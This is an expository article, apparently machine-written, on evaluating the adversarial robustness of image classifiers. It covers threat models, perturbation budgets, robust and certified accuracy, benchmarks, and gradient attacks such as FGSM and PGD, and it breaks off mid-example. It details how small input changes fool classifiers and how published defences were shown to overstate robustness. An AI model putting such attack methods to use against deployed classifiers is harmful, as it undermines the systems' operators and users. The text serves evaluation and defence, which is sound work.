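# Measuring the adversarial robustness of classifiers by attack: white-box, transfer and query attacks, and what the results show

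## Why robustness is measured by attacking the classifier

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the correct answer when somebody deliberately makes small changes to the input. Many image classifiers that do very well on ordinary test pictures fail on the same pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. For most classifiers, nobody can prove how many inputs are safe from such changes, so researchers estimate the number by attacking the classifier. They run a program that searches each test input for a small change that makes the classifier answer wrongly, and they count the inputs for which it finds none.

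An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset that much of this research uses, consists of colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so each picture is a list of 3,072 values, usually rescaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Training and attack both need a finer measure of error than right or wrong, so they use a loss, a number that grows as the logits of wrong classes rise relative to the logit of the correct class. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and equals $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class.

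The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the classifier's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within stated limits so that the classifier gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. The limits belong to the threat model, which for Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On images the capability is typically a cap on the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a very common choice, the size of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε is the most this may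 be. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every one of the 3,072 values up or down by at most eight of the 255 steps in its range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition in symbols. For an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, an input $z$ is an adversarial example if

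$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $g_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $d$ is the number of pixel values. None of the three conditions mentions the correct label of $z$. Evaluators assume that it is still $c$, and they have to choose ε small enough for that to be safe.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change. Leaving an input unaltered counts as an allowed change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

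Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the classifier per test image, but robustness depends on how the classifier handles every permitted version of each image. With a budget of 8/255, each pixel value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Sampling a few of them does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or thousand samples are often enough to estimate average behaviour, but random sampling can easily miss the worst case. For example, if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

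### What a successful attack proves and what a failed one leaves open

An attack is a search procedure that takes a correctly classified input and returns a candidate adversarial example. If the candidate meets the three conditions above, the input is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier once. If the attack returns nothing, that result alone doesn't show whether no adversarial example exists or the search missed one.

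Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under every attack that was run. It counts all the robust inputs plus an unknown number of vulnerable ones that the attacks failed to break, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for that test set. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) notes that how close the bound is to the true value depends on the strength of the attack. Running another attack and counting its successes along with the earlier ones can lower the measured figure but never raise it.

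A certificate approaches the same quantity from below. It is a proof, exact or with a stated probability, that no allowed change alters the classifier's decision on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a certificate exists. Both halves matter, because, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, a certificate establishes only that the decision is stable, and a classifier can be stably wrong. Some inputs without a certificate may be robust all the same, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

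$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{measured robust} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, attacks break 350 of those, and a verifier (a program that searches for proofs) certifies 300. Robust accuracy on this test set is between 30% and 55%, and the other 250 images are unresolved. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better verifier could raise the lower one. Without a verifier, the only proven lower bound is zero. Most published evaluations don't use one, so a reader who takes a reported "55% robust accuracy" as a measurement is assuming the attack missed very little.

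The ordering also helps check the software. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean, certified and attacked accuracy for its networks and notes that attacked accuracy cannot fall below certified accuracy. If it does, and the certificates are exact, there is an error, such as an attack that exceeded its budget or an unsound verifier.

Even a successful attack needs checking before it counts as proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of this annual contest settle disputes between verifiers. When one tool claims to have proved a property and another claims a violation, the second has to produce the input that violates it. In 2026 the organisers required that input to respect the stated limits with no numerical tolerance. They also recomputed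 the network's output in a fixed software environment, since rounding can flip a decision very close to the boundary. Anyone who attacks a classifier can do the same by saving the altered inputs, measuring their distance from the originals and running the classifier on them again.

### A linear classifier worked through

A very small example shows both the true answer and the error that a weak attack makes. The classifier has three input values and two classes, A and B. It computes the score $s = w \cdot x + b$, the logit of A minus the logit of B, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$. It predicts A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The input $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4)$ has the correct label A. Its score is $1.2 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2$, so the classifier predicts A, with probability 0.77 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.26.

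An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε may move each of the three values by up to ε. The attacker lowers the score most by moving each value against the sign of its weight, so the first goes down, the second up and the third down. These moves lower the score by 2ε, ε and 0.5ε, or 3.5ε in total. The lowest score the attacker can reach is therefore $1.2 - 3.5\varepsilon$, which is zero at $\varepsilon = 1.2/3.5 \approx 0.343$. This arithmetic certifies that the input is robust to any budget below that value and shows that it is not robust to any budget above it.

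The gradient of the score with respect to the input is $w$ for every input. With ε now set to 0.4, one step of that size against the sign of each entry of $w$ always leads to $(0.2, 0.6, 0.0)$, where the score is −0.2, the loss has risen to 0.80 and the answer is B.

Suppose an attacker instead ignores the gradient and draws each of the three changes uniformly at random between −0.4 and 0.4. The flip needs the score to drop by more than 1.2, and the largest possible drop is 1.4, so the draw has to land close to the corner of the cube of allowed changes that the gradient step reaches. If the draw falls short of that corner by $a$, $b$ and $c$ along the three axes, the flip requires $2a + b + 0.5c < 0.2$. The draws that meet this condition fill a small pyramid at the corner, with edges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 along the axes and a volume of $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 / 6$. The cube has a volume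 of $0.8^3$, so a random draw has a 1 in 384 chance of causing the flip.

Imagine a test set of inputs that all have this same score and the correct label A. Their true robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 is zero. The figure an evaluator would expect to report depends entirely on the attack:

| Attack at ε = 0.4 | Expected measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 random draw per input | 99.7% |
| 100 random draws per input | 77% |
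| 1,000 random draws per input | 7% |
| 1 step against the sign of the gradient | 0% |

Random changes are more likely to flip a classifier's decision when there are only three input values than when there are many. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if each input value can move by at most ε, a change aligned with the weights shifts the score in proportion to the number of values, whereas random changes with a mean of zero cancel out on average. The handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset have 784 pixel values. If all 784 weights have the same size $m$, the aligned change shifts the score by 784ε$m$, while the standard deviation of the shift from a uniform random change is about 16ε$m$. For an input that flips only at half the aligned shift, a random change would have to produce a shift of 24 standard deviations, which will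 not happen in any number of trials that a computer can run. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the aligned change on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier of this kind, that distinguished threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on the clean digits and 99% at ε = 0.25.

Real networks show the same contrast. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested a small network with two hidden layers on digits from its training set. Crafted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) raised its error to 100%. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the crafted change, caused 5%. An evaluator who used only the noise test would have called this network robust. Few evaluators today would rely on noise alone, but a gradient attack with a badly chosen step size or loss can also miss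 adversarial examples. Croce and Hein retested published defences and found that nearly all had overstated robustness.

If a gradient step fails to change a linear classifier's decision, no allowed perturbation can change it, because the step reaches the lowest score available. A gradient step isn't guaranteed to do this for other classifiers, which is why proofs of robustness are scarce for them.

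### Why certificates are usually unavailable

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, but a neural network does not, because it has nonlinear units between its linear layers. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As the input changes within its perturbation budget, units switch on and off, and the network computes a different linear function for each pattern of on and off units. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the direct way to get an exact answer, which is to fix every unit as on or off, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for each combination. With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

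Good solvers avoid most of this work. The solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in *Reluplex* (2017) splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. This let them prove properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single example for a network with 5 input values and 300 neurons. Image classifiers have thousands of input values and often millions of units. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves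 that verification is hard even for a shallow network with one hidden layer and a single output.

This hardness is asymmetric in the same way as the evidence from attacks. Checking an adversarial example takes one run of the network, but no comparably short proof that none exists is known in general.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and some networks are much easier to verify. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* describes an exact solver that is fast on networks trained for provable robustness but much slower on normally trained ones. Verifiers can also trade exactness for speed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a complete verifier, which settles every case given enough time, needs exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one solves a simplified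 problem in polynomial time but sometimes returns "unknown".

The simplest incomplete method is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of values each unit can take from the ranges of the units before it. The computed ranges include every possible value but can be too wide, because the method ignores how units vary together. Suppose two units both compute ReLU($x$) for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the score is the first minus the second plus 0.5. The score is always 0.5, so the decision never changes. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so it gives the score a range of −0.5 to 1.5. Because this range includes both signs, the method cannot certify the decision. In a deep network, these overestimates accumulate from layer to layer.

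Another method uses the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, a bound on how far the outputs can move per unit of movement in the input. If both distances are Euclidean and the largest logit exceeds the second largest by $M$, no input change smaller than $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter the decision. However, $L$ is hard to find. A quick estimate multiplies the constants of the individual layers, but Brau and colleagues call the result typically too pessimistic to yield a useful certificate. For example, ten layers that can each double a change give an estimate of 1,024, even if the whole network never magnifies a change by more than a small fraction of that.

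The bounds become useful when a classifier is built for certification. Lipschitz-bounded networks keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at a known small value. Other methods train the network so that its intervals stay narrow. *Position* (2025) notes that such approaches require large changes to training and restrict the choice of architecture. Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, but replaces it with a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. The certificate holds with a stated probability, requires many runs per input, and covers only the vote, not the original classifier.

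None of this gives much help to an evaluator who receives an ordinary trained image classifier and may not rebuild it. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in 2026, and their contest rules allow timeouts and the answer "unknown", both of which score zero points. A gradient attack needs about one forward and one backward pass through the network per step, as training does, so anyone with enough compute to train a classifier also has enough to attack it.

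### Origins

Attacks on classifiers predate the current interest in deep networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces them to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s, in which small edits to a message could get it past a linear classifier, and rejects the common belief that the field began in 2014. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013 for barely visible changes, which they found by searching for the smallest change that would cause an error.

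In the same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently posed the attack as an optimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). The attacker uses gradient descent to lower the classifier's "malicious" score while staying within a maximum distance of the original input. The paper already distinguished attackers with perfect knowledge, who have the trained model itself, from attackers with limited knowledge, who know only the type of classifier and the features it uses and have some data of the same kind. Attackers with limited knowledge train a stand-in and attack that. The main test was on a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords, where the attacker may add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords got past a linear classifier almost every time. Attacks using a stand-in trained on 100 files, with labels obtained from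 the target, did only slightly worse than attacks with full access.

The neural networks in that experiment seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack's gradient descent stops after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, the search continued, and many more malicious files got past the same networks.

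## Fixing the threat model, the metric and the test sample

An evaluator has to set rules for the attacker before running any attack, because the rules determine what counts as a break. In the PDF experiment, for example, the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Anyone who later tries to refute the claim must follow the same rules. If developers claim that a classifier is robust to changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.5, fooling it with ℓ∞ changes whose ℓ2 length exceeds 1.5 reveals something useful about the classifier but doesn't refute the claim.

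### The attacker's goal and knowledge

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose. Robust accuracy counts every error, so it measures robustness to untargeted attacks. In some applications, one kind of error matters much more than the others. The makers of a malware detector, for example, worry more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

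A classifier looks more robust if the evaluator counts only targeted successes, because these are harder to achieve. Targeted attacks can still be useful when any error counts. Many untargeted attacks lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class, whereas targeted attacks raise its confidence in another class. Carlini and colleagues note that trying each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) target each of the nine most likely wrong classes and count any resulting error as a success. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this covers every wrong class.

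The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) distinguishes four levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. A transfer attacker has only training data and uses it to train a substitute model. A score-based attacker sends inputs to the target model and sees the class probabilities, while a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted class. Score-based and decision-based attackers are also limited in how many queries they may send.

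Real attackers can combine these resources. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, therefore describe a black-box attacker by how detailed the target's feedback is, whether the attacker can query the target interactively, and the amount and quality of the attacker's auxiliary data. They used this scheme to look for unfair comparisons between published attacks. In one case, they gave substitute models to a baseline attack that already had query access, and the results overturned the claims of the paper that had reported beating it. A comparison between two attacks means little if one used information that the other could have used but wasn't given.

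When in doubt, the evaluator should assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep small secrets that are easy to replace and that the attacker cannot extract. For example, the defender can draw fresh random noise for every prediction and keep it secret, as long as the attacker knows its distribution. A single random vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because the attacker can recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

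A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget, but the reverse isn't true. The threat model should include a limit on queries, since the owner of the target can enforce it, but usually not a limit on gradient steps, because a white-box attacker computes those on their own machine. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

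### The norm and the budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers whose budgets have become customary. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Scionis and colleagues also use ℓ1 budgets of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet.

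These budgets allow very different changes. The table shows how an attacker can change the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image under each budget, measured in steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Norm and budget | Spread evenly over all values | Concentrated on as few values as possible |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 steps each | No gain: still at most 8 steps per value |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3 steps each | 1 value moves by about 127 steps |
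| ℓ1, 12 | 1 step each | 12 values move across the full range |

Moving every value by the full ℓ∞ budget gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, but the ℓ2 budget lets the attacker alter a single value far more than the ℓ∞ budget does. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robustness under one norm doesn't guarantee robustness under another. Scionis and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes. Its measured robust accuracy was 66.7% at the ℓ∞ budget and 62.7% at the ℓ2 budget, but only 7.8% at the ℓ1 budget. A classifier trained against ℓ1 changes scored 51.7% at the ℓ1 budget and 35.7% at the ℓ∞ budget. Calling either classifier "more robust" without naming the norm would be misleading.

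These particular numbers have little justification. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers chose the thresholds so that the true label should stay the same. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) write in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that they know of no reasons given for the exact values. Both statements can be true, since the aim of keeping the label fixed does not explain why 8/255 is better than 6/255 or 10/255. The customary values have also changed. Dong and colleagues used a fixed budget of 16/255 for some of their ImageNet measurements, four times the RobustBench figure.

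An ℓ∞ budget must be below 0.5 to be useful, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues put the practical limit much lower, noting that noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, less than a sixth of that, so it looks fairly safe for preserving labels. But there's no evidence that it marks a natural boundary between small and large changes.

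An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 allows a smaller change per value on a large image than on a small one, and ImageNet classifiers take images of different sizes. Dong and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the ℓ2 length by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. An ℓ2 budget is not fully specified without the image size and the range of the pixel values.

All of these budgets leave out changes that alter many pixels by a large amount but preserve the label, such as a slight rotation, a shift of the whole picture or a change of colours. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that passing an ℓp test doesn't imply robustness to more realistic attackers, who need not respect such a budget, but that a classifier that fails one almost certainly isn't robust to them. In other domains, the size of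 the change may be the wrong criterion. A malware author, for example, can change as much of a program as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

### From broken images to a metric

Take again the classifier that gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and loses 350 of them to attacks. Its measured robust accuracy is 55%. Its attack success rate depends on what the evaluator puts in the denominator:

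- 350 of the 900 correctly classified images, or 38.9%.
- 350 of all 1,000 images, or 35%.
- 450 of 1,000, or 45%, if the 100 images that were wrong from the start count as successes.

Dong and colleagues calculate the success rate of untargeted attacks over correctly classified images, but that of targeted attacks over all images. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change in the predicted class as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong, so an attack that corrects a mistake also counts.

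If the denominator is the number of correctly classified images, the metrics are related by

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

The attack success rate alone can therefore mislead. A classifier with 60% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 48%. One with 90% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 54%, even though the attack succeeds twice as often.

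The evaluator can also drop the fixed budget and measure how large a change the attacker needs. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and the evaluator reports the mean or median size of these changes. An imperfect attack finds changes that are larger than necessary, so this metric also tends to overstate robustness. A success rate is useless here because an attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed.

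Two classifiers can have the same average robustness but different robust accuracy at a given budget. Suppose the smallest change that fools classifier P is 8/255 for every image in a test set. For classifier Q, it is 1/255 for half the images and 15/255 for the other half. The mean is 8/255 for both. At a budget of 4/255, P has a robust accuracy of 100% and Q has 50%. At 10/255, P has 0% and Q still has 50%.

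The robustness curve retains this information. If $d(x_i)$ is the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on image $x_i$, with $d(x_i) = 0$ for images that it already gets wrong, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,d(x_i) > \varepsilon\,].$$

The robustness curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε is zero and can only fall as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting this curve instead of robust accuracy at a single budget. Measuring it takes a modest amount of computation. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image, and sorting those distances gives the whole measured curve. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator can use binary search to look for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image.

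### When the order of classifiers changes

Curves for different classifiers can cross, so which one looks better can depend on the budget. Risse and colleagues measured this on small CIFAR-10 networks. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 62%, and a network trained to minimise a bound on its worst-case loss had 57%. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network had 32% and the other 43%, and at 8/255 they had 8% and 27%. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use.

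Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two sets of budgets with no budget in common, there exist a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. Curves can therefore cross anywhere. Their experiments are weaker evidence than the proof, since each measured curve is only an upper bound and a crossing might come from an attack that worked badly on one network. Even so, a comparison at a single budget can mislead. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness from 2019 and 2020 that they checked, 12 gave results for only one budget. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues still found widespread rank changes across budgets.

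A curve can also show that a network was trained too narrowly for the test. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The slope of both curves changed at about 0.1, possibly because training had pushed the decision boundaries just beyond the budget, which improves the score at 0.1 but does little for larger changes.

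A 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues showed that many things besides the budget can change the ranking. They ran 15 attacks against 16 classifiers, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, and deliberately included defences that other researchers had already broken. The table gives the accuracy of three of their CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Random self-ensemble is a defence that averages predictions over random noise.

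| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarial training | Random self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, repeated gradient steps | 0.0% | 48.3% | 23.5% |
| Transfer, same steps on a substitute | 70.3% | 70.2% | 60.0% |
| Score-based queries (NES) | 0.0% | 65.5% | 79.7% |
| Score-based queries (NATTACK) | 0.0% | 48.6% | 48.6% |

An evaluator who ran only the transfer attack would have concluded that adversarial training achieved nothing, and one who ran only NES, which estimates the gradient from the target model's outputs, would have ranked random self-ensemble first. Dong and colleagues think that defense's random predictions made the gradient estimates useless. NATTACK, which instead learns a distribution of promising changes to the image, removed the apparent advantage entirely.

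Dong and colleagues also reported that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did better than the standard form at a budget of 0.05 but worse at 0.15. This reversal matters less in practice, because 0.15 is almost five times the customary budget of 8/255 and not far below the level at which most CIFAR-10 pictures become unrecognisable. The reversals in the table are more troubling because they occur at the customary budget. The networks and attacks are now too old for these figures to guide the choice of a defence, but the benchmark still illustrates how an incomplete set of attacks can produce the wrong ranking.

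### Taking the worst case for each image

Measured robust accuracy counts an image only if it survives every attack, because an attacker needs just one method that works on it.

Suppose a classifier labels all ten test images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1 to 4, and attack B breaks images 3 to 7. Measured robust accuracy is 60% under A alone and 50% under B alone. Together they break images 1 to 7, so the correct figure is 30%. Reporting only B's 50% would count images 1 and 2 as robust, although A breaks them. Averaging would give 55%, an even larger overestimate. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

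In symbols, let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the classifier is still right on image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator should report

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a s_a(x_i) \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_a(x_i).$$

The evaluator has to save the outcome for each image, since the 30% can't be calculated from the totals of 60% and 50% alone. Running the attacks in sequence saves time. After A has finished, B needs to try only images 5 to 10. It breaks 5, 6 and 7, which gives the same 30%. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard works this way.

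Carlini and colleagues concede that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image figure. But the evaluator can't know that without computing both, which requires no further attacks once the original ones have run. All the attacks must share a threat model, though. Pooling successes under an ℓ∞ budget with successes under an ℓ1 budget measures robustness to an attacker who may choose either budget, which is legitimate but supports a different claim.

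### How many test images

A test set is a sample of the inputs that a classifier might meet, so a different sample would give a somewhat different figure. If an evaluator draws $n$ images at random and a share $p$ survives the attacks, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a measured robust accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is ±3.0 percentage points with 1,000 test images and ±1.0 with 10,000. Both sample sizes are common. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 images from ImageNet, while Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images from each dataset.

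Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise than these intervals suggest, because images that are easy or hard for both don't affect the difference between them. Suppose one classifier survives on 620 of 1,000 images and another on 600. If the samples were independent, the 2-point gap would have an interval of ±4.3 points. But if both classifiers were attacked on the same images and only 60 had different outcomes, with the first surviving on 40 of those and the second on the other 20, the interval shrinks to ±1.5 points. The evaluator can then be reasonably confident that the gap isn't due to the choice of images.

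These intervals cover only sampling error, which can go in either direction and shrinks as the sample grows. They don't cover the error from weak attacks, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high. Suppose the attacks break 40% of the test images but miss a fifth of the vulnerable ones. Then 50% of the images are vulnerable, and the true robust accuracy is 50% instead of the measured 60%. With 10,000 images, the evaluator would report 60% ± 1.0 percentage points, which is ten points too high. Testing more images would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

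Testing 1,000 images instead of 10,000 widens the confidence interval by two percentage points on each side but leaves ten times as much computing time for each image. When computing time is limited, this is usually a good trade if there is any real doubt about whether the attacks are strong enough. Certificates remove the error from weak attacks but not the sampling error, since each one covers only the image it was computed for.

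### Clean accuracy and an undefended baseline

Robust classifiers usually have lower clean accuracy than undefended ones, and a robust accuracy figure alone does not show how much lower. Most papers report the defended classifier's clean accuracy, but readers also need an undefended classifier's clean accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison in July 2026 for 186 defended classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points, first against the best undefended classifier on each dataset and then against an undefended classifier with exactly the same architecture, where Bunzel could find one.

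| Dataset and budget | Defended classifiers | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended | Gap to same architecture (number matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 (30) |

The gap to the best undefended classifier overstates how much accuracy the defence loses, because part of the gap comes from better architectures. The same-architecture column is fairer, but for the CIFAR datasets it uses only a minority of the classifiers. Bunzel matched most of the others to a related architecture. The baseline accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, so even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. The ImageNet figure is the most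 reliable, since all 30 classifiers have an exact match.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The most robust classifier in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a measured robust accuracy of 75.3%. The best undefended one has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, and it's reasonable to assume that it would fail on nearly every attacked image, as the undefended network did in the white-box test by Dong and colleagues. If a share $q$ of all inputs comes from an attacker, the two classifiers make equally many errors when

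$$99.5(1-q) = 93.6(1-q) + 75.3q,$$

which gives $q \approx 7.3\%$. Below that share, the undefended classifier makes fewer errors overall. The threshold falls if errors under attack do more damage than ordinary ones, and it rises if better attacks push the 75.3% down.

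## Gradient attacks with full access to the model

An evaluator who has the model's parameters can let the gradients guide the search, so white-box attacks of this kind usually come first.

These attacks look for the allowed change δ that makes the loss $L$ largest:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Practical attacks only approximate the solution, and they differ in how they move around inside the budget and in which loss they use.

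### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest approach is to pretend that the loss is linear and take the one full step that is optimal for a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient per image. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a small maxout neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. When they trained a similar network on FGSM examples, the error fell to 17.9%. This drop is weak evidence of robustness because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

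*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack described below, notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. The gradient gives a linear approximation of the loss that is accurate only near the original image, and a full step of ε can go beyond that region.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With step size α, the update is

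$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big) \Big).$$

The projection Π returns the nearest allowed input. For an ℓ∞ budget, it simply clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range 0–1. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shortens any change that is longer than ε. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.)

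A small example shows why the extra steps help. Take a classifier with two input values and two classes, and an image where both values are 0.5. Let $a$ and $b$ be the attacker's changes to them, with a budget of ε = 0.4. The score, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one, is

$$s = 0.5 - a - 0.5b + 4ab,$$

and the classifier is right as long as $s$ is positive. The gradient of the score is $(-1 + 4b,\; -0.5 + 4a)$. The cross-entropy loss rises whenever the score falls, so each step goes against the sign of this gradient. With α = 0.2 and a start at the original image, PGD proceeds as follows.

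| | $(a, b)$ | Score | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.50 | (−1.0, −0.5) |
| After step 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.36 | (−0.2, +0.3) |
| After step 2 | (0.4, 0) | 0.10 | (−1.0, +1.1) |
| After step 3 | (0.4, −0.2) | −0.12 | |

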